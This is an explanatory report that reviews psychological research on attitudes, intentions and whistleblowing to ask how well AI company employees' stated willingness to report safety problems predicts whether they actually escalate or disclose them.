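# Do stated ethical commitments predict whether AI staff raise safety concerns?

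## What counts as a commitment and what counts as raising a concern

Companies that build advanced AI systems rely on their own staff to notice when something is wrong. A worrying test result, a skipped check or a security lapse usually shows up inside the company first, and outsiders may learn of it late or never. Staff have said a lot in surveys, open letters and interviews about how seriously they take such problems. Suppose 90% of employees at one of these companies say in an anonymous survey that they would report a serious safety problem. An outsider such as a regulator would want to know whether most serious problems at the company would reach someone able to fix them, and might also wonder whether the 10% who said no are the ones who would keep quiet.

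How much more an employee knows than an outsider depends on the outsider. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, measures the gap by how many months into the future an outsider would have to see to be as well informed as an insider. Its author talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time and expects the answer to be different for readers who don't. Most regulators and nearly all of the public have no such contact, so whether staff are willing to speak matters more to them.

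### Values, attitudes, intentions and acts

A stated commitment is anything a person says they value or believe they should do. Some kinds of statement predict later conduct better than others.

"I care about AI being safe" expresses a value. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes because values apply across situations, while attitudes usually concern a particular action or object. People also rank their values, and almost any act involves several of them. In Schwartz's scheme, concern for the welfare of others conflicts with achievement and power. An engineer may sincerely value safety and still stay silent because another value takes priority at the time.

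An attitude is a person's evaluation of an act, such as reporting a failed test to the board. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the act on a scale from bad to good (Conner and Norman, 2025, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*). Many researchers now separate judgements of whether an act is worthwhile from judgements of whether it is pleasant, since these can differ when, for example, someone thinks reporting is valuable but dreads doing it.

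An intention is a decision, or an instruction to oneself, to act. It can name a goal, as in "I intend to get fit", or a behaviour, as in "I intend to exercise five times a week", but only the behaviour can be checked against a diary. The 90% in the imagined survey stated a conditional intention about what they would do if a problem came up.

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed existing research and found strong links between attitude and behaviour only where both measures concerned at least the same target and the same action. So asking staff whether they care about AI safety is a poor substitute for asking them about reporting a failed test. In the theory of planned behaviour, attitude, perceived social pressure and perceived behavioural control (how able a person feels to carry out the act, given the obstacles) shape intention, and intention shapes behaviour.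 People may still not do what they say they will, which researchers call the intention–behaviour gap.

### What counts as raising a concern

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the definition of whistleblowing that researchers cite most: current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice alone. People who report anonymously still count, as do those whose jobs include reporting wrongdoing, such as internal auditors.

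In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) draw three conditions from this: there is wrongdoing to observe, the observer and the wrongdoer belong to the same organisation, and the information goes to someone who could put things right. Complaining to a friend fails the third condition, and a journalist publishing a leak fails the second.

Some scholars use a narrower definition of whistleblowing that covers only disclosures to outsiders. In *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024) define it as a voluntary disclosure that enters the public record and goes to an external body, although two of them had used the broad definition a year earlier. A safety tester who sends management a damning result because the job requires it is a whistleblower under the broad definition but not the narrow one. The broad definition is more useful for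 AI staff because, as Fischer and colleagues note, most whistleblowers try internal routes before going outside.

Escalation means taking a concern to someone inside the organisation with the power to act on it. It overlaps with internal whistleblowing but is wider, because a safety concern need not allege wrongdoing. For example, releasing a model after a short round of tests may be lawful. Near and Miceli let the observer judge whether an act is legitimate, so an employee who reports the release as immoral is still blowing the whistle. Suggesting another week of testing is not whistleblowing, but it is also escalation.

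Refusing to do work one considers wrong or unsafe also differs from raising a concern, and so does resigning. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit". Someone who quietly turns down a project or leaves for another job has made a sacrifice, but hasn't told anyone who could fix the problem.

### Ordering the acts by cost

Some ways of expressing an attitude, such as ticking a box, take seconds and expose nobody to risk, while others can end a career. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, base a theory of attitudes on such differences. They revive the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of ranking the acts that express an attitude by difficulty, then judging the strength of a person's attitude by how far up the ranking that person will go. An act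 can be difficult because it takes money, time or effort, or because it goes against what others expect. For safety concerns at a company, a plausible ranking is as follows.

| Act | Typical cost to the person | Does someone able to act learn of the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an anonymous survey | A few minutes | No |
| Signing an open letter | A name on the public record, among other names | In general terms |
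| Escalating internally | Friction with the people who decide pay and projects | Yes, inside the company |
| Refusing work | Open conflict with a manager, possibly the job | Only if the person gives the reason |
| Resigning | Salary, colleagues, access to information | Only if the person gives the reason |
| Disclosing externally | Dismissal, legal trouble, exclusion from the field | Yes, outside the company |

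In the strict version of Campbell's idea, anyone who performs a difficult act will also perform every easier one. Kaiser and Wilson find that unrealistic and use a probabilistic version, in which someone who performs a difficult act is likely to perform the easier ones. They also expect researchers to check the order of difficulty in each new setting.

The order of risk could easily be different at AI companies. For a tester whose job is to report faults, escalation may carry almost no risk. A letter that criticises one's own employer may be riskier than a word with a manager. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy proposal, mentions thirteen current and former employees who publicly called for a "Right to Warn", and anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. Contracts also affect the risk. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers,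 OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from future contracts after they drew public attention in May 2024, and released former employees from most existing ones. Such a change makes it less risky to speak out after resigning.

However the other kinds of commitment are ranked, an anonymous survey answer should come last, because a future whistleblower and a colleague who will stay silent can both tick the same box without risking or giving up anything.

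### From noticing to reporting

To get from a commitment to a report, an employee has to notice a problem, judge it serious, feel responsible for doing something, intend to act, act, and choose a channel that reaches someone with the power to respond. Dozier and Miceli proposed a similar sequence in 1985, adapting research on why bystanders do or don't help in emergencies. Fischer and colleagues condense it to four phases and don't require people to go through them in order. For example, someone who sees no way to correct a problem may decide afterward that they were never responsible for correcting it. Another person may weigh the costs first and look for better evidence only if the risk seems worth taking.

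The first step, becoming an observer, excludes most people. An observer is someone who has seen a reportable problem or has evidence of one. An employee who never becomes an observer is never tested, so years of silence are not evidence for or against their survey answer.

In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing was serious. An odd result from an AI system may at first meet neither condition, because it could reflect a dangerous capability or a bug in the test.

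People also feel less responsible for a problem when more people know about it. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students who only imagined the scene put their own chance of helping at roughly 90%, whether alone or in a group of three. When the researchers staged it, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% helped when in the group. Picking up jigsaw pieces is very different from accusing an employer, but the students' mistaken belief that the presence of others would not affect them is relevant, because a whole team will often know about a safety problem at an AI company.

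The last step can fail for mundane reasons. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with AIWI's founder, reports that most insiders at leading AI companies did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy.

Respondents to a hypothetical survey question skip the early steps, because they are given a problem and told it is serious. In real life, some people drop out at each step. If four in five observers got through each of the five steps after noticing, about a third would report the problem (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This is only a rough calculation because the steps influence one another, but it shows how the overall reporting rate can be low even when most people get through each step.

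### Reading the numbers

The reporting rate is the share of observers who told someone able to act. If a company has 1,000 staff, 50 of them see a problem and 20 of those report it, the reporting rate is 40% (20 of 50), not 2% (20 of 1,000). Fischer and colleagues cite a survey at a military base in which 26% of observers had reported, and one of the Australian public sector in which 39% had.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise in step). Conner and Norman use the convention that 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation between people in one quantity is associated with variation in the other. A medium correlation of 0.30 explains 9% of the variance, and the other 91% is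 associated with other factors or chance.

Studies often use odds ratios when the outcome is yes or no. If 75% of one group report a concern, their odds of reporting are 3 to 1. If 50% of another group do, their odds are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio between the groups is 3, but the first group is only 1.5 times as likely to report (75% versus 50%). For a predictor with many values, such as a score on a scale, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when the score rises by one unit.

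### Getting the level right and getting the ranking right

Employees' statements can accurately predict how many people will act without helping to identify which ones. They can also identify who will be more likely to act but give the wrong total. In a hypothetical example, four employees state what they would do, and all four later see a serious problem. The same four people could work at either of two labs, and each person's answers would be the same at both.

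| Employee | Stated chance of reporting | At lab A | At lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | Silent | Reports |
| Ben | 90% | Reports | Silent |
| Chloe | 60% | Reports | Silent |
| Dev | 55% | Reports | Silent |
| All four | 75% on average | 75% report | 25% report |

The correlation between what staff say and what they do doesn't measure how closely their average stated likelihood of reporting matches the actual reporting rate. At lab A the two match exactly, but the only person who stays silent gave the highest figure, so the correlation is negative (−0.65). At lab B the average stated likelihood is 50 percentage points too high, but the only person who reports gave the highest figure, so the correlation is positive (+0.65). Subtracting 50 points from everyone's answer at lab B would correct the average without changing the correlation.

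Elections provide real examples of both, because official records show who voted. In one study that Dunning describes, 90% of eligible students in a psychology class said they would vote in a US presidential election, and 61% did. Self-predictions still distinguished voters from nonvoters fairly well. In one of the voting studies, they had a correlation of 0.51 with actual voting, which is large by the usual convention.

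Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 11,025 interviews from before the 2008 US presidential election to turnout records. Of those interviewed, 84.1% said they were "almost certain" to vote, and the same share voted. The totals matched because about 1,230 people who were almost certain they would vote did not, and about as many who had been less sure did. A statistical model using the answers together with age and gender explained only 4.0% of the variation in who voted. Replacing the answers with past voting raised this to 10.8%.

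Even so, the answers did help predict voting. The odds of voting were about 6.5 to 1 among people who said they were almost certain to vote and 1.2 to 1 among those who said they would not, an odds ratio of about 5.4. The odds ratio can be this large while the answers explain so little of the variance because only 201 of the 11,025 respondents said they would not vote. A survey at a lab where 90% of staff give the same answer has a similar problem. Even if the other 10% are much less likely to report a concern, the survey can't be used to predict who among the 90% will report one.

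## How attitudes and intentions lead to behaviour, and how well they predict it

The theory of planned behaviour is the standard psychological account of how attitudes lead to acts. It extends an earlier theory in which attitude and social pressure form an intention, which leads to the act. The earlier theory works for things people can do at will, but many acts depend on time, skill or other people's cooperation. *Theory of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991) kept intention central, as a sign of how hard a person is willing to try, and added perceived behavioural control to account for these obstacles.

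### The theory step by step

The theory starts with beliefs. Someone thinking about an act expects it to have certain outcomes, and each outcome matters more the likelier it seems and the better or worse it would be. Attitude is the sum over all the outcomes that come to mind:

Attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Here b is how strongly the person believes the act will lead to an outcome, and e is how good or bad that outcome would be. Perceived social pressure, which Ajzen calls the subjective norm, has the same form:

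Subjective norm = n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …

This time n is how far the person thinks a particular individual or group would approve, and m is how much the person wants to go along with them. For perceived control, c is how likely the person thinks it is that something will help or get in the way, and p is how much difference it would make:

Perceived control = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

The three totals form the intention, and intention and control together produce the behaviour:

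Intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

Behaviour = w₄ × intention + w₅ × perceived control

Researchers estimate the weights (w) from data on many people, and Ajzen expects them to vary between acts and situations. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) explains why perceived control appears in both equations. It affects intentions because people seldom intend to do what they think is beyond them. It helps predict behaviour because people who feel in control put in more effort once they start, and because it stands in for actual control, which researchers rarely measure. If people misjudge how much control they have, Ajzen told Armitage and Conner, "all kinds of possibilities open up".

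### An engineer with a failed evaluation

Suppose an engineer called Maya finds that a model has failed a safety evaluation a week before its release. She is deciding whether to tell the head of research. The numbers below are invented. The strengths b, m and c range from 0 to 1, and the scores e, n and p range from −3 to +3.

| Part of the theory | What Maya believes | Strength | Score | Product |
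|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | The company will delay the release and fix the fault | 0.7 | +3 | +2.1 |
| Attitude | Her manager will resent it | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Subjective norm | Her teammates would approve | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Subjective norm | Her manager would disapprove | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Perceived control | She knows who can stop the release | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Perceived control | She may not have time to repeat the test | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |

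Maya's attitude is +0.9, her subjective norm is −0.6 and her perceived control is +0.8. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, her intention is 0.36 − 0.12 + 0.24 = +0.48 on a scale from −5.4 to +5.4, so she leans slightly towards escalating. With weights of 0.4 for intention and 0.1 for control, her behaviour score is +0.27. This score is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores and is not a probability.

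Her colleague Tom has the same attitude. But he thinks his teammates would disapprove too, so his subjective norm is −2.6, and he doesn't know who can stop a release, so his perceived control is −1.0. His intention is 0.36 − 0.52 − 0.30 = −0.46, and his behaviour score is −0.28. A survey that measured only attitudes towards escalating a failed evaluation would give Maya and Tom the same score.

### What the pooled studies found

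Armitage and Conner pooled 185 tests of the theory of planned behaviour published by the end of 1997. Attitude, subjective norm and perceived control together explained 39% of the variance in intention. Subjective norm was the weakest of the three predictors, partly because many studies measured it with a single question. In the 63 tests that also measured behaviour at a later date, intention and perceived control explained 27% of the variance in behaviour. Perceived control added only about 2 percentage points to what intention explained alone.

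In 44 of the 63 tests, people reported their own behaviour, and the theory explained 31% of the variance. In the other 19, researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records, and the theory explained 20%. Armitage and Conner also describe a study of tax evasion in which attitudes correlated with the evasion people reported but not with the evasion shown in official documents. People may remember or describe their conduct in a way that fits their opinions, which is a reason for caution about any study in which employees say both that they believe in reporting problems and that they have reported some.

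A 2002 synthesis by Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behaviour, so intention accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour (cited in Sheeran and Webb, 2016, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*). Later estimates are mostly lower. They include meta-analyses of health behaviour (McEachan et al., 2011) and driving behaviour (Hai et al., 2024), and *Longitudinal tests of the theory of planned behaviour* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2024), which pooled 87 studies that followed people over time. Conner and Norman's 2025 review compares these three with three others.

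| Meta-analysis | Acts studied | Attitude with intention | Intention with behaviour | Attitude with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armitage and Conner | Many kinds | 0.49 | 0.47 | – |
| McEachan and colleagues | Health | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Hagger and Hamilton | Various | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Hai and colleagues | Driving | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average of six in Conner and Norman | Mostly health | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

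These correlations partly reflect people continuing to do what they already did. Someone who already runs three times a week will both intend to run next week and do it. When researchers take past behaviour into account, the average correlation with behaviour drops from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions and from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes. Conner and Norman think the lower figures may be a little too low, because studies tend to measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike. But an employee who has never seen a serious safety problem has no record of reporting or ignoring one, so the lower figures are probably still the better guide for most AI staff.

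### How prediction weakens along the chain

In the theory, attitude affects behaviour only through intention. If that is right, the correlation between attitude and behaviour equals the correlation between attitude and intention multiplied by the correlation between intention and behaviour. If both are 0.5, people whose attitude is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average will be, on average, half a standard deviation above average in intention and a quarter of one above average in behaviour. Attitude and behaviour therefore correlate at 0.25. This means attitude explains about 6% of the variance in behaviour, although it explains 25% of the variance in intention, and intention explains 25% of the variance in behaviour.

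Suppose 200 employees have all seen a problem, 100 of them have a favourable attitude to reporting, and 100 of the 200 report it. A correlation of 0.5 between attitude and reporting would mean that 75 of those with a favourable attitude reported the problem, compared with 25 of the others. A correlation of 0.25 would mean about 62 and 38.

Attitudes predict behaviour slightly better than the two links alone would imply. Multiplying Conner and Norman's averages for the links (0.51 × 0.42) gives 0.21, but the studies found an average correlation of 0.30 between attitude and behaviour. Attitude, or something that goes along with it, therefore also affects behaviour without passing through the stated intention. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* pooled 88 studies and found a higher average of 0.38.

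A value such as "I care about AI being safe" is less directly linked to behaviour than an attitude to reporting is. If the value and the attitude also correlated at 0.5, and the value affected reporting only through the attitude, the value would correlate with reporting at 0.125 and explain less than 2% of the variance.

### What happens when experimenters change intentions

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) tests whether intentions cause behaviour, which correlations can't establish. It collects 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intention or to a comparison group. The treatments raised average intention by 0.66 standard deviations relative to the comparison group (d = 0.66) and average behaviour by 0.36 (d = 0.36). The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of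 the comparison group and did more of the behaviour than about 64% of it.

The two main figures in this result are consistent with the correlations, although psychologists often cite it as evidence that intentions matter less than the correlations suggest. Dividing the change in behaviour (0.36) by the change in intention (0.66) gives 0.55 of a standard deviation of behaviour for each standard deviation of intention, almost exactly what one would expect from a correlation of 0.53. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) contrasts correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 from surveys with 0.08 to 0.18 from experiments. These aren't directly comparable, because the experimental figures are for the effect of being in the treatment group, which changes intention by only part of a standard deviation.

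Better evidence comes from 15 other experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, in which the treatment barely changed intention (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. A treatment can teach a skill or build confidence, so people may act differently even if their intentions are no stronger. If the main result includes the same 0.20, intention accounts for only the remaining 0.16, and the ratio falls from 0.55 to about 0.27 (0.16 divided by the 0.59 difference in intention). This correction is rough, as the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2016, including Ajzen) pooled 123 treatments based on the theory and found that they changed behaviour by 0.50 on average. Conner and Norman give the effect on intention as 0.34, from 70 treatments. It is hard to see how behaviour could change more than intention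 if treatments worked only by changing intention.

The correlations also reflect circumstances that affect both intention and behaviour. A person with free evenings and a gym next door is more likely to plan to exercise and more likely to do it. An experiment can strengthen the plan without changing those circumstances, so behaviour can change less than intention does. The size of this gap varies. In eleven experiments on physical activity that Rhodes and Dickau pooled in 2012, the effect was 0.45 on intention and only 0.15 on behaviour. *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found effects of 0.64 and 0.41, but identified no technique that reliably improved both.

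Staff's stated intentions can help predict who will report a problem even if those intentions don't cause the reporting. For example, a secure visa or a supportive manager may make people more likely both to say they would report and to do it. Whether intentions cause reporting matters to a company that trains its staff until more of them say they would escalate. Unless the training also makes escalating easier, the company should expect actual escalation to rise less than the survey correlations imply.

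### Most of the gap comes from people who meant to act

People can depart from an intention by failing to do what they intended or by doing what they didn't intend. In *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013) counted both in ten studies with 3,899 participants, using public health guidelines for exercise as the standard.

| | Exercised enough | Did not |
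|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

About nine in ten people who didn't intend to exercise did not, while only 54% of those who intended to exercise did. A stated intention not to exercise therefore predicted behaviour much better than a stated intention to exercise. If the same holds for reporting safety concerns, a survey in which nearly everyone says they would report consists mostly of the less informative answer.

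Sheeran and Webb list reasons why people fail to start acting on their intentions. Some forget. Others miss their opportunity, which is more likely when opportunities are brief or rare, when there is a deadline, or when there are several ways to act and the person hasn't settled on one. Some have second thoughts because they made the plan in a calm state and didn't allow for how they would feel when it was time to act. Maya could run into all of these in the week before the release. She could still be deciding whether to write to the head of research or the security team, or repeating the test to be sure, when the model ships.

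### The dispute over retiring the theory

In 2014, Sniehotta, Presseau and Araújo-Soares published *Time to retire the theory of planned behaviour*. Ajzen replied the following year that the theory was "alive and well, and not ready to retire".

The results above support the theory only in part. It treats intention as the main route to action, yet treatments change behaviour without changing intention, and past behaviour predicts much that the theory's own variables miss. The largest group of failures is people who intended to act and didn't, and the theory offers little explanation for them beyond a lack of control. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. If control decides whether intentions succeed, intentions should predict behaviour better among people who feel in control, but Armitage and Conner found this in only nine of the 19 studies with a suitable test. A later analysis of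 36 tests, which Conner and Norman (2022) cite, did find the effect. A one-unit rise in intention went with a rise in behaviour of 0.56 where perceived control was high and 0.42 where it was low.

In the theory's defence, its main correlations have hardly changed in decades of testing, and Sheeran and Webb report that intention predicts behaviour better than attitudes, norms, risk perceptions or personality do. Naskar and Lindahl (2025) still call the theory pre-eminent in its field. For this report, whether the theory fully explains behaviour matters less than whether its measures predict it, and they do, moderately. The critics' evidence is a reason not to treat a stated intention as strong evidence that someone will act.

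### What makes the prediction better or worse

The question needs to match the act, which psychologists call the compatibility principle. Ajzen and Fishbein define an act by its target, action, context and time. For Maya, the context is a company where her manager objects, and the time is before the release. A question that leaves out the manager lets respondents imagine an easier case. Mismatched measures can differ widely. In a workplace study described by Kruglanski and colleagues, about 80% of participants never went to a union meeting, and 91% of those who stayed away had a favourable attitude towards the union. The researchers had asked about the union rather than about attending its meetings.

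The wording of the question matters too. Armitage and Conner separated studies that asked what people wanted to do from those that asked what they intended to do or thought they would do. Attitude, subjective norm and control explained 54% of the variance in wants, but only about a third of the variance in intentions and in people's predictions of their own behaviour. But wants were the poorest predictors of behaviour, although only three studies tested this. Someone can want to do the right thing without having considered what it would involve.

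In Conner and Norman's 2025 review, behaviour correlates at 0.30 with how people expect an act to feel, but at only 0.19 with how worthwhile they think it is. When studies include both measures and account for past behaviour, only the expected feeling still predicts behaviour. This is a problem for surveys about reporting, because staff can agree that reporting is worthwhile and differ mainly in how much they dread it.

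Intentions also differ in strength. In their 2022 paper, Conner and Norman call an intention strong if it lasts, resists attempts to change it, and affects what the person notices and does. They reanalysed a study of almost 1,000 adults who rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they intended to get the recommended amount of exercise over the next month. The share who got that amount in all four weeks was 17% among those at the neutral point, 28% among those who answered 5, 33% at 6 and 51% at 7, so about half of even those who agreed most strongly fell short. A survey that reports everyone from 5 to 7 as "agreeing" therefore groups together people with quite different chances of acting.

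How stable an intention is seems to matter most for how well it predicts behaviour. Across seven studies, intentions that stayed the same over time correlated with behaviour at 0.60, and those that changed at 0.27. An employer can't tell the two apart from a single survey, but could by asking the same people again some months later.

People are also more likely to carry out an intention when they feel morally obliged to, or expect to regret doing nothing. Many of those who say they would report a dangerous system presumably feel both. But declaring an intention in public may make people less likely to act on it. According to Sheeran and Webb, this happens when the intention shows what kind of person someone is and other people notice it, apparently because being recognised already provides some of the satisfaction of acting. That could apply to an engineer with a reputation for caring about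 safety, though nobody appears to have tested it on anything as serious as reporting an employer.

Difficulty and social pressure can also weaken the link between attitude and behaviour. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005) pooled 797 studies in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* For an act of average difficulty under average social pressure, attitude and behaviour correlated at 0.41. When both difficulty and pressure were one standard deviation higher, the correlation was 0.30, so the variance explained fell from about 17% to 9%. These estimates are for pressure to perform the act, whereas the pressure on Maya is mostly to keep quiet. Pressure in either direction should make people with different attitudes behave more alike, but the estimates don't come from cases like hers.

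There is some contrary evidence on difficulty. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, an analysis of five surveys on environmental behaviour, found an average correlation of 0.54. The link was weaker only for extremely easy and extremely difficult acts, which the analysis attributed mainly to method. When almost nobody performs an act, behaviour varies too little to correlate strongly with attitudes. The weak correlation would then be partly a statistical effect, but a regulator would still have trouble using attitudes to identify the few people who will act.

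### From exercise to reporting an employer

Most of this research concerns health, which Conner and Norman's 2025 review lists as a weakness. Raising a safety concern differs from exercising, which is private, can be put off until the next day, and is unlikely to put anyone's job at risk. An engineer may go over a manager's head only once in a career, with colleagues watching.

Several findings suggest that intentions would predict reporting less well than they predict exercise. Reporting is harder and the social pressure is greater. Most employees would also have very little experience of reporting, and Sheeran and Webb conclude that experience at first makes intentions more stable and so more predictive, until habit takes over. A safety problem could also arise years after a survey, and in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, changes in intention had larger effects on behaviour when the follow-up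 came within about 11 weeks. However, stable intentions can still predict behaviour after a long delay, as intentions to eat healthily did for people's diets six years later.

Habit is one of the main things that weakens the effect of attitudes and intentions on behaviour. People don't report their employer out of habit, so their attitudes and intentions may matter more for reporting than for routine behaviour. In a pooled analysis of 87 treatments that successfully changed attitudes, the effect on behaviour was larger for occasional acts such as cancer screening than for frequent ones such as dieting. Persuasion also seems to work similarly outside health. A review of 702 studies found that messages matched to their audience had similar effects on health, environmental, political and prosocial behaviour.

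The closest comparison in these reviews is probably Beck and Ajzen's 1991 study of dishonesty, which Armitage and Conner describe. Beck and Ajzen used the theory of planned behaviour to predict cheating, shoplifting and lying. The theory's measures explained between 12% and 55% of the variance in behaviour six months later, depending on the act. But the participants reported their own behaviour, and their wish to look good accounted for about 5% of the variance in their stated intentions.

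Based on these findings, a correlation of about 0.3 between answers to a well-worded question about reporting and actual reporting would be a respectable result. A vaguer question about caring for safety should predict reporting less well. These expectations are extrapolated from studies of people deciding whether to go to the gym. Studies that apply the theory to whistleblowing can test them if they measure actual reporting as well as the intention to report.

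## Stated willingness to report compared with actual reporting

In 2012 the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange published an experiment that gave Dutch students the chance to report a researcher for misconduct. As Fischer and Gollwitzer describe it, an experimenter told each student that his pilot study of sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations. He then asked the student to write a message recommending the study to fellow students, using words such as "exciting" and "incredible" and leaving out the harm. The student could write the message, refuse, or report him to the university's ethics committee. To report him, the student only had to tick a box on a form and put it in a mailbox in the room.

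Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter. In a separate group of 138 people asked to predict what they would do, only 4% thought they would write the message. The other 96% expected to refuse or report, compared with the 23% of the students who did. Accounts of the experiment usually put the share who predicted they would report at about 65%, roughly seven times the share who did. The 9% represents only 14 people, so the rate among similar students could easily be anywhere from 6% to 15%, but even 15% would be far below the prediction.

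### Predicting a refusal and refusing

The people who made the predictions may have differed from those who faced the experimenter. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 600 University of Palermo students to six groups of 100. One group read a description of the scene and predicted what they would do. The other five met the experimenter, who now planned to isolate people for 72 hours and said that his career mattered more to him than a participant's safety. This time the researchers offered no way to report him and recorded only whether students refused.

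| What the students faced | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| A written description (prediction only) | 86% |
| The request, after two other students in the room had objected | 76% |
| The request, plus a demand to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The request, minutes after turning down a different unethical one | 42% |
| The request, after hearing that the previous student had refused | 26% |
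| The request alone | 21% |

The gap between 86% and 21% is about as large as the one in the first experiment, and differences between the groups of students can't easily explain it. Psychiatrists made a similar mistake about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, expecting 1% of participants to give the strongest electric shock when about 65% did.

The prediction was nearly right for students who saw two others object first. Hearing about an absent student's refusal barely helped. People who imagine the scene may overlook how hard it is to be the only one objecting. In the jigsaw experiment described earlier, people helped less when others were present, but those others hadn't already acted. Maya's teammates probably make it harder for her to escalate if they have seen the failed evaluation and said nothing. If one colleague speaks up, that could make it much easier.

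Some of the students who refused had no ethical objection. One thought the research was valuable but didn't want to attend the meetings, and two said they would have written the message if the others hadn't objected. Counting refusals therefore overstates how many people acted on principle, and the same could be true of counting reports.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also warn that the question "What would you do?" may have hinted that something was wrong. Participants who met the experimenter may have liked him and felt they were doing him a favour by writing the message. These possibilities make it harder to attribute the whole gap to overconfidence. But a survey that asks employees what they would do about "a serious safety problem" gives the same hint, which is a reason to expect them to overestimate how likely they are to report it.

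### What the students can't tell us about employees

The students had little to lose by objecting. They had just met the experimenter, he had no say over their careers, and in Palermo he had already paid them their €4. So fear of retaliation can't explain most of their silence. Surprise, politeness and a habit of going along with authority seem more likely explanations.

An employee has much more at stake than the Palermo students did, but also more time. The students had two minutes alone to think, while an employee can often check the evidence, talk to a friend and wait for a better moment. Employees may also know more about what is normal in their field. Some of these differences would raise the reporting rate and others would lower it, so 9% is a poor estimate of the rate at any company. The two workplace surveys cited at the start of this report found that 26% and 39% of observers had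 reported.

Nobody in either experiment both made a prediction and faced the experimenter. The results therefore show that people as a group expected too much of themselves, but not whether those who were surest they would refuse were more likely to do so. The closest evidence is from a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes that the Palermo students filled in after deciding. Those who had refused scored lower, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, which explains less than 3% of the variance in who refused.

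In the 2012 experiment, the students who complied, refused and reported did not differ significantly in personality or background, but only 14 reported, so the researchers could have missed small or moderate differences. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), however, found that people who scored high on a personality scale called Honesty-Humility were more likely to report in a game played for real money. In the game, a manager could keep money intended for a charity, and an employee who reported this lost money too.

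Games like this one help separate the effect of cost from the effect of only imagining the situation. In a version by Butler and colleagues, employees say whether they would report their manager for breaking the law before they learn whether the manager has done so. Their answer is a stated intention, as in a survey, but it is binding, so anyone who says yes pays if the manager has broken the law. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared two studies that used hypothetical scenarios with two that used games or staged situations. More than 60% of people reported wrongdoing in the hypothetical scenarios, but fewer than 40% did in the games and staged situations. The studies were chosen partly for convenience and their methods differ in other ways, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that people are less willing to say they would report when they could lose something by saying so.

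### Research on intentions to report

Most research on whistleblowing measures what people say about reporting, not whether they report. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of intentions to report, with 289,458 participants. In 54% of the studies, participants read a hypothetical scenario and said what they would do. Participants gave general views on whistleblowing in another 32%, and answered questions about past events in only 14%.

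In these studies, ethical commitments correlate fairly consistently with intentions to report. Twelve found that people with more favourable attitudes to whistleblowing had stronger intentions to report, and others found the same for people with moral courage or strong moral convictions. But some of this correlation may arise because people who want to look good overstate both their convictions and their intentions.

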